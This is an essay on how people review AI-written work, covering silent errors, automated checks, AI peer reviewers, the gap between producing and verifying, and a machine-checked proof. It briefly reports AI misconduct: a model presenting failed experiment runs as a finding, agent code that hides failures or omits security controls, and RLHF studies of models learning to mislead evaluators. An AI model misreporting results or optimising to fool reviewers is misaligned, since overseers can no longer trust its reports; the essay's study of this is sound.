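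Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would reset their beliefs for each new task. That seems too strict, because an AI that is good at one task is often good at others, so it makes sense to carry some beliefs over. Doing so is harmful when the AI's strengths are uneven and a reviewer moves from a task it does well to one it does badly.

Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that the line between what an AI can and can't do is invisible and keeps moving. They cite a study of consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Compared with consultants who had no AI, those using GPT-4 were faster and did better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did worse on a task outside them.

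Some of Saßmannshausen and Wagener's examples come from older models. They write that language models are good at writing a poem in Spanish but bad at writing one of exactly 25 words. A reviewer who learned to count the words may now be guarding against an error that newer models seldom make. Mollick adds that the unevenness of Fable 5.2 no longer consists of simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. It is probably also harder to learn and to explain to a colleague.

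### Grading open-ended work at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI could do its staff's work, which meant judging open-ended output against an expert standard. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help and about as much context as a new employee would get. Staff then graded the results by hand using a rubric, a list of points that good work should satisfy.

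Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these points on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with their text limit set too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To catch this, a reviewer has to know that such a failure rate suggests a faulty set-up. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

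The tasks come from one organisation and reflect its tastes, so the scores may not apply elsewhere. But they show that people can turn part of an expert's judgement into a written standard, at least for work they do regularly. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, did something similar for code. Its graders judged whether a project could accept an agent's changes without substantial extra work, and looked for five kinds of failure. The first was missing or incorrect core functionality, and the last was "other code quality issue(s)", which covered anything outside the first four.

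Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's October test, the best models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis but fell short on open-ended ones such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Clearly defined tasks are also the easiest to hand over completely. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Bainbridge made a similar point about displays of target values, writing that if a computer can generate the correct values, it should also be able to do the monitoring. So the easier a standard is to write down, the less a person is needed to apply it. Over time, reviewers are likely to be left with the work that is hardest to specify, where they depend most on their own knowledge.

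### A difference of degree

Operators don't always have a simple target either. Target values are harder to display when tolerances change during a batch, and a reading on target can be misleading. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects. A controller may keep a tank at 80°C by driving a failing heater harder and harder, until it can no longer make up the difference.

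An unforeseen fault has all three properties in the table: it is new, several responses might be acceptable, and no procedure fully covers it. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. The readiness argument is mainly about such cases, so it doesn't depend on operators having a target during a serious fault. On an ordinary day, operators can easily compare the process with a target, but reviewers have no such comparison. Reviewers therefore need, even for routine work, the kind of knowledge that operators need mainly in an emergency.

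Much of the work reviewers see has a partial target, such as a word limit, a specification or a company filing that contains the right figure. Reviewers can also create a target by writing down what they expect before they read the draft. Simkute and colleagues note that writing a prompt is a form of production, so the person writing it has a natural opportunity to record those expectations. In the contract example, the manager could have written down one question beforehand: what happens at the end of three years if we do nothing?

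## Errors that raise no alarm

Plants have alarms, so operators don't have to catch every fault by watching for it. Bainbridge thought people were so bad at watching for unlikely events that an automatic system with sound signals had to do it. A horn reaches an operator who is bored or looking at another panel, so it compensates for much of the poor attention described in premise 4. She added that operators in a large plant also need alarms to get to the right place quickly.

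A summary that leaves out a renewal clause looks much like one that includes it, and the manager may not find out for three years. This is a silent error, one that triggers no visible failure, so somebody has to go looking for it. Automated checks (tests, compilers, proof checkers and AI reviewers) can flag some kinds of error without human attention. Whether reviewers are worse off than plant operators depends on how well these checks work compared with plant alarms.

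### Where plant alarms fail

Bainbridge did not think alarms solved the problem. Too many flashing red lights confuse an operator, so she wanted some form of alarm analysis as well. Automatic control can also hide a fault, like the failing heater in the previous section, until it is beyond control. Engineers of her time considered it a strength that people's performance declines gradually under strain instead of stopping suddenly. She did not want computers to copy this, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Alarms can break too, and an operator who has seen them work for years is unlikely to notice. She proposed giving the operator artificial help, including "alarms on alarms" if necessary.

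The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows several of these failures together. In March 1979 a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. A shift supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

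The plant also had no instrument to show whether water covered the reactor core, and an alarm can sound only for something that engineers thought to measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for such an instrument. The staff relied on the water level in another tank, which misled them.

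Operators are therefore less well served than a simple comparison with reviewers suggests. Code reviewers also have an equivalent of the valve light. A green tick beside a code change means that the change passed certain tests, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the code is right.

### Work that fails quietly

Code has an advantage over prose because a faulty program can raise an alarm by crashing. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, argues that such code tends to lose this advantage. If a program can't reach the list of current prices, for example, it could stop with an error message or carry on with last year's prices. *AIRA* describes a consistent lean towards the second behaviour, in which the program absorbs errors and returns optimistic values with no sign in the output that anything is wrong. It adds that people write such code less often, so ordinary review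 is not set up to find it. If that is right, AI-written programs tend to hide their failures, which Bainbridge asked engineers to avoid.

Other silent errors involve something missing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed silent failures, in which agent-written code passed its tests despite a security weakness. In 22 of them, the agent had left out a security control that the task required but that nothing in the existing code pointed to. In nine, the code could look secure in isolation, but its safety depended on deployment details that the task had not specified. A reviewer can read every line of such a change and find nothing wrong with any of them, just as the colleague reviewing the contract summary could not see that a clause about returning data was missing.

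### Thirty-six programmers and their silent defects

The most direct test of what reviewers do without an alarm comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, had a silent defect once, and had a visible defect once:

| Condition | The agent's code | The supplied checks |
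|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that exposes the problem |

Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description. They moved on when they were satisfied.

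The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39 percent. After 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so a manager would have learned very little by asking these reviewers how sure they were. They readily spotted the visible failures, but that comparison slightly overstates the benefit of an alarm, because the alarm identified the problem and they could not continue until they had dealt with it.

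The reviewers missed most of the silent defects even though they had two of the advantages described in earlier sections. They chose when to move on, so hurry isn't an obvious explanation, and four of their six tasks contained a defect, so the prevalence effect can't account for the misses.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this does not show that slower checking would have found more. More interestingly, they spent 62 percent of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show who was checking properly.

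Success rose with programming experience. The six beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1 percent, and the seven advanced ones 57.1 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support premise 2, that checking needs the knowledge people gain by doing the work, although participants rated their own skill and the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. Even the advanced programmers failed to fix about three in seven of the defects, so the results offer little reassurance to a firm that relies on its experts.

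### Where the checking broke down

In one task, the agent had to calculate each club member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective code treated a refund like a cancellation, ignoring it instead of subtracting it. If a member paid £50 and later got it back, the total should have been £0, but the code gave £50.

A participant who reran the supplied example would see nothing wrong. One who went further and tested a cancelled charge would also see nothing wrong, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Only a test that included a refund, or a close reading of the refund code, would expose the defect.

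Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, across all the silent-defect tasks:

| Stage | Reached it | Stopped just short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 of 71 | 6 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.)

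Participants did some extra checking in over nine cases out of ten, so laziness explains little of this. But in 29 of the 43 misses, they never aimed a check at anything specific to the task. They reran the example, or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying for what. When they had evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. An alarm supplies this kind of evidence, so having one would probably have helped these reviewers a lot. It would not have helped all of them, because in five cases the wrong output was on the screen and the participant did not see that it was wrong, which can easily happen without a target value to compare it with.

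After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. They fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. They did extra checking no more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. Feedback may have helped, and so may practice with the tasks. One participant said that the results made them suspect a trap, but most employers can't keep reviewers that suspicious for long.

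A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would be alarming if it held up, because reviewers of good AI see many correct items in a row. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

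The 39 percent figure shouldn't be generalized far beyond the experiment either. Success ranged from 1 in 12 on a task about merging class times to 9 in 12 on the refund task, so a different choice of defects would have changed the average. The researchers planted the defects, the tasks were short, and one participant admitted checking less because the stakes seemed low. Nobody reviewed human-written code for comparison, so the study can't show that AI made the defects harder to find.

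### Why wrong answers read well

Without an alarm, reviewers rely on rougher signs of error. People who write about something they don't understand are often vague at the difficult step, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, attributes this to models producing the most probable continuation, which makes their code look plausible even when it is faulty. This explanation leaves out much of how companies train current models, but the observation about plausibility doesn't depend on those details.

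He also points out that when an AI's change has already passed its tests, reviewers who approve it without understanding the system get no warning, and can go on believing that they understand it. Programmers who change an unfamiliar system by hand find out quickly if they don't understand it, because their change doesn't work.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared advice from an AI with advice from other people. The human advisers were least persuasive when they argued for false claims that they believed to be false, so something in how people argue seems to reveal the truth. The advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest for human advisers. A record of helpful advice made the AI more persuasive, but had no such effect for the humans. That last result fits Bainbridge's observation that people stop checking a system that has been working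 well, though the study concerns advice, and a finished report may work differently.

Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), with 25 people in each condition, participants judged more of an AI's answers correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and this included wrong answers. The study defines false trust as

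false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and a reader accepts 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. If explanations lead the reader to accept 5 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, false trust rises to 20 out of 85, or 24 percent. The reader accepts more right answers than before, but anyone who uses the accepted answers is worse off because a larger share of them are wrong.

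Training could make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first is trained to get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, training rewards the model for sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now out of date. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and programmers had ten minutes to judge a program. People approved the models' work more often after this training, although it was hardly more accurate, and they accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers. The trained coding model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

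The size of that effect has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems. In the reading task, training had cut the passages so short that more than 85 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that scored the answers never saw the passage. Under those conditions, the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this in one version of the reading task and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training and the original effect disappeared. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain the coding model. They still think that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this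 has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

Together, the two papers suggest that approval teaches a model to persuade mainly when the approver can't check the facts. Many reviewers are in that position, such as one who never opens the company filing behind a revenue figure.

Even without such training, review leaves behind the errors that look right. If an AI makes 100 errors, half of them obvious and half plausible, and a reviewer catches 95 percent of the obvious ones and 30 percent of the plausible ones, then two or three obvious errors and 35 plausible ones get through. Over 90 percent of the errors in the accepted work are then plausible. The same happens when people review each other's work. A reader who finds no obvious errors in accepted work has therefore learned little about how many plausible ones remain.

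### Automated checks as substitute alarms

Unlike readers, automated checks don't get bored, and most of them are cheap to run on every version. What each one covers is clearest from the refund defect:

| Check | What sets it off | What gets past it | Would it catch the refund defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Code that breaks the rules of the programming language | Valid code that does the wrong thing | No |
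| Test | A result that differs from the expected one in a case somebody wrote down | Cases nobody wrote down | Only if a test includes a refund |
| Proof checker | A step that does not follow from the rules and the earlier steps | A formal statement that doesn't say what people meant | Only if the statement says to subtract refunds |
| AI reviewer | Anything it recognises as a problem, in code or prose | Hard to predict, though omissions are a known weakness | Perhaps |

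A compiler, a test and a proof checker compare the work with something definite, so they work like an alarm on a tank with a target value. Proof checkers are the strictest. They can cover every possible input where a test covers one, and mathematicians use them to check proofs of new results. But somebody must first write a formal specification of what the program should do. If the specification defines a member's total as the sum of the approved charges and leaves out refunds, a proof checker will certify a program that ignores them.

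Tests can miss errors that their writer didn't think of. The programmers who judged code for Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the problems came with about 34 tests each, written by people with no time limit. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the tests and the supplied check, and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". By contrast, practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that they put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving AI-written code. But these are self-reports, and the people in the experiment might have said the same.

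So the missing alarm affects some kinds of review more than others. A reviewer may be better off than an operator when a strict check covers the error, because the check runs before anything has gone wrong and the work waits while somebody investigates. Without such a check, nothing makes up for poor attention, and the readiness argument applies more strongly to reviewers than to operators with good alarms. Contracts, reports and research papers have few strict checks beyond spelling and arithmetic, and the only alarm with broad coverage for them is another AI.

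### What AI reviewers catch

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The models easily found the first set of errors because they were so basic, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure.

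Of the 100 errors, the best of the 11 systems in his table, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors, but adding different models did, so a second opinion is more useful from a different AI. Even so, the systems tended to miss some of the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

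All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Like the missing water gauge at Three Mile Island, an omission gives a reader nothing to react to. In one case, Litvak deleted the details of the authors' preregistered plan and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and kept the one that worked. None of the systems asked about this, as a careful human reviewer would.

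Litvak didn't measure false positives, meaning comments that report a problem where there is none. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Many of its other comments may be right, since the papers had flaws of their own. But somebody has to read them all, which would take over four hours per paper at five minutes each. Together, the 11 systems made about 364 comments per paper, including duplicates. Pooling their comments catches more errors, but without good sorting it also recreates the flood of alarms that Bainbridge warned about.

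Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false positives in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the systems clean copies. For most of the systems, fewer than 10 percent of the comments on clean copies were clearly false. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30 percent of these were false for the astrophysics papers and 67 percent for the machine learning papers. A reader who finds that two in three warnings about the mathematics are false will probably start to skip them all, including the correct ones.

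The best systems caught 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. With the same model and tools, the coding agent Claude Code caught 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when the researchers gave it a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61 percent when they gave it detailed instructions. Two teams that both say "an AI reviewed it" may therefore have had very different reviews.

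Misused citations were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers but never did, and it caught 27 percent of these errors at best. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to fetch them, and it caught 47 percent. Skepthical lost this advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. The AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment also missed errors because they skipped lookups. An organisation that wants an AI reviewer to open the sources should make that step compulsory.

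The researchers were testing a system they had built themselves, and they didn't cover issues such as missing controls or whether a result is important. Both they and Litvak note that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Both studies used models from around the first half of 2026, and newer models may well do better.

### How AI reviews compare with human ones

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models, which had read the manuscripts as first submitted.

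| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically clear. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues think this limit made the test harder for the AI. It could equally have helped, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out trivial ones, and a person with the same limit might have scored higher too.

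About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and most of these were correct. But the three models together raised only 46 percent of the human reviewers' points, although they commented on the same parts of the paper 83 percent of the time. Replacing the human reviewers would therefore lose many of their criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21 percent of comparisons, against 3 percent for two human reviewers, so a third AI tends to contribute less to a panel than another person would.

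Kim and colleagues list 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and human reviewers did not. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: a weak grasp of the methods customary in a subfield, losing track of long papers and their supplements, and overstating minor faults. In the first case, the AI reviewers lack the long-term knowledge that experienced reviewers have.

This study doesn't show how many errors the AI reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the papers contained. The planted-error studies do measure this, but only for artificial errors. Both kinds of evidence support using AI reviewers alongside people more strongly than they support replacing a human review with an AI review that finds no errors, at least with the models tested.

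### Who checks the checks?

Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. With AI reviewers, that job often falls to another AI. Litvak used a language model to decide whether a comment matched a planted error, and spot-checked a few of its decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies, and compared the panel's detection decisions with a person's on one paper. Kim and colleagues had scientists rate the criticisms, so their quality ratings are more reliable, but they too used a model to count how often reviewers overlapped.

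A plausible explanation attached to an answer can mislead AI judges as well as people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found this effect in AI models that judge answers to questions about images. An AI reviewer that reads the writer's explanation before the work may therefore be swayed in the same direction as the human who reads it next. If so, their two approvals are weaker evidence that the work is correct than they seem.

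An organisation can test a check by adding known errors to its drafts, much as a plant tests an alarm by setting it off on purpose. Suppose a team adds 20 errors and the AI reviewer finds 14, or 70 percent. If it also finds 35 genuine errors, the drafts probably contained about 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50, so about 15 remain. The test takes little work, though someone has to remove the added errors afterwards. It can also cover human reviewers, who otherwise rarely get feedback on the errors they miss.

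The estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Litvak suggests calculating it separately for each kind of error, so that if a check finds a tenth of the planted errors of one kind, each real error it finds of that kind counts as ten. As he says, this fails for errors that no system can catch, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A drill also tests only for the failures that its designers thought of. The valve light at Three Mile Island could have passed a test every week, because it correctly showed that the signal had been sent.

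For now, people still have to ask what a passing check has left out. As AI reviewers improve, people may get less practice at this. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* did it well on a task about merging duplicate tags, where "HIIT" and "hiit" should count as the same tag. The participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test tags that differed only in capitalization, and wrote a test that did, which the code failed.

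## Work the reviewer could not have produced

Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could probably have written the short programs they were checking. Anyone reviewing the five-page paper that Anthropic released on December 2, 2026, however, is judging work that no person had managed to produce. In it, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

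Plant operators, like some reviewers of AI-written work, monitored a machine that outperformed them. Plant computers decided faster than operators and weighed more variables, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. But her operators, or the generation before them, had once run the plant by hand, less well than the computer but well enough to keep it going. Practice on a simulator, or a short spell of manual control in each shift, could therefore maintain the skill they needed in an emergency. For some AI-written work, people have never had a comparable skill to maintain.

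An engineer who has written no code for two years can recover the skill by practising. Someone who has no legal training and is checking a will never had the skill, but a lawyer could teach it to them. Nobody knew how to build the object in Claude's paper, so nobody could have taught mathematicians to build it.

Much of the AI work that looks superhuman is work a person could do more slowly. For example, an analyst could have written the 140 company briefs in Lijo's experiment in a few weeks. When a reviewer could not have produced the work even with more time, the question is whether they can still check it.

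### Factors and routes

The generation–verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one. It can be very large. Suppose that someone asks which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to give 8051. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first to work is 83, the 23rd prime. Checking the answer takes one multiplication:

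83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051

A person who could never have found a number's factors can still be certain they are right by multiplying them together, whoever or whatever found them.

The gap between finding an answer and checking it depends on the method as well as the problem. Someone who notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it in seconds as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). For numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy for a computer, but finding the factors is so hard that widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.

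Now take a van that leaves a depot, visits stops A, B and C, and returns. The distances in kilometres are 4 from the depot to A, 6 to B and 5 to C, then 3 from A to B, 4 from B to C and 7 from A to C. An AI proposes the first route in this table:

| Route | Length in km |
|---|---|
| Depot, A, B, C, depot | 4 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 16 |
| Depot, A, C, B, depot | 4 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 21 |
| Depot, B, A, C, depot | 6 + 3 + 7 + 5 = 21 |

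A reviewer can check that the route is 16 km long by adding four numbers. Checking that no shorter route exists also means ruling out the other two possible routes, counting a route and its reverse as one. With ten stops there are 1,814,400 routes, and with twenty there are more than a quintillion, so this second check soon becomes too hard to do by hand, even though adding up the length of one route stays easy. Good software can rule out most of the routes in large groups, but the reviewer then has to trust the software or check how it ruled them out.

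Reviewers face both kinds of claim, often about the same piece of work. "This change fixes the crash" is like the length of the route, because a reviewer can mostly check it by running the program once on the case that used to crash it. "This change has no security holes" is a claim about everything an attacker might try. In the contract example, a reader can look up whether the notice period is 90 days, but to confirm that the summary omits nothing important, they have to consider everything it might have included.

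### Is checking generally easier?

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about this for years because it is crucial to a plan to have AI do alignment research and have people judge the results.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, gave five reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One was that evaluation is easier than generation, which he said holds across many domains, including alignment research. He left open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, for example whether code is easier to evaluate than to write if the evaluator can't run it.

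In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave two exceptions to the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Leike agreed. He was claiming only that evaluation is easier in academic research.

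The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the general principle that checking work is easier than producing it rests on a biased sample. People who believe it tend to have in mind puzzles like factoring, which belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

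One reply is that a reviewer doesn't need to judge every possible program. If someone submits a program that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the reviewer can refuse it and ask for a simpler one. As discussed earlier, refusing takes little effort, and here it answers much of the objection. A firm can insist on code that its staff can follow, even if code they can't follow would also work.

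Refusing doubtful cases helps only if the reviewer can tell which cases are doubtful. In a discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that selecting strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. He attributed this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He argued that evaluation isn't easier than generation when this is the main problem.

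Whether he is right depends on how common good proposals are compared with convincing bad ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good proposal and is fooled by only 1 percent of the bad ones. If one proposal in ten is good, about one in twelve of the accepted proposals is bad. If only one in a thousand is good, about ten in eleven of the accepted proposals are bad, although the reviewer is just as careful. A system that searches for whatever gets accepted makes this worse by raising the 1 percent. So even a very good reviewer may be of little use on a problem where good answers are much rarer than convincing bad ones, and the hardest research problems may be like that.

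A reply in the same discussion was that nobody knows how serious Goodhart's problem is for alignment research in particular. Another common reply is that if people couldn't recognise good alignment proposals, they would miss good human ones too, and the field would be stuck with or without AI. That is a fair point about how hard the subject is. It doesn't show that AI proposals are as safe to judge as human ones, because a human researcher usually hasn't tried thousands of versions of an idea to see which one reviewers like best.

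*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that, contrary to the old intuition, today's coding agents can easily produce complex solutions, and verifying them reliably is the harder problem. Much of this change comes from production getting easier. A large code change may be no harder to review than it was five years ago, but an AI can now produce one in minutes. For a reviewer, how easily the AI produced the work matters much less than whether they have the ability and the time in their working day to check it.

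Leike's principle therefore seems too general, and so does any flat denial of it. Evaluation is easier for some claims and harder for others, and one piece of work can contain both kinds. Mathematics is close to the easy extreme, and research planning is close to the hard one.

### A five-page proof and its reviewers

The invariant subspace problem is about rules that move the points of a space in a regular way, as a rotation does. When a globe turns, points on its axis stay on the axis and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. The question was whether every well-behaved rule of this kind (a bounded linear operator) on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. The origin and the whole space don't count, and the subspace must be closed, which means that it contains every point that its own points approach.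 A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, and can have infinitely many dimensions.

Mathematicians had often misjudged the answer to the invariant subspace problem. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013 that the answer was yes. Other mathematicians found a gap within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a proof that the answer was yes. More than three years later, specialists had endorsed neither. So checking a proof can be slow and inconclusive even when people wrote it.

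Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. It built the operator from blocks that act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that an invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result in early November and found the proof on November 14. Researchers at Anthropic then confirmed the proof and worked with Claude to improve the writing. They could confirm it even though no one had found it before Claude, just as a reader can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8051 without having had to find the factors.

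Anthropic also released a version for the proof checker Lean and published the code so that outsiders could check it. Antipov reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the main theorems also passed two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron.

One outside group, Go Check Yourself, did so within days. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the code from its source files and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea also published a step-by-step explanation of the construction for human readers.

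People still have to judge whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians meant. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks this. A separate document lists where the Lean version departs from the paper. For example, the two use different kinds of limit to build the operator, and one estimate in the code contains a factor of two that the paper doesn't have.

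The result would have been worthless if the Lean statement had said "Banach", because the computer would then have accepted a proof of something mathematicians had known for about forty years. In the 1980s, Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself traced each term in the Lean statement back to its definition and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces.

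They also tried a deliberately wrong version. When they deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, the proof no longer passed, which was correct because the statement is false without that requirement. Applying the operator repeatedly to any point other than the origin and taking all the combinations of the results gives an invariant subspace that is too small to fill the whole space, though it may not be closed.

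### How much of the statement must people read?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simpler example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural translation of this into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

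Readers may also assume that the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reviewer who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

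The length of a proof matters little to someone who has to check the statement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said was more than 250,000 pages long (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). No one will read all of that, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

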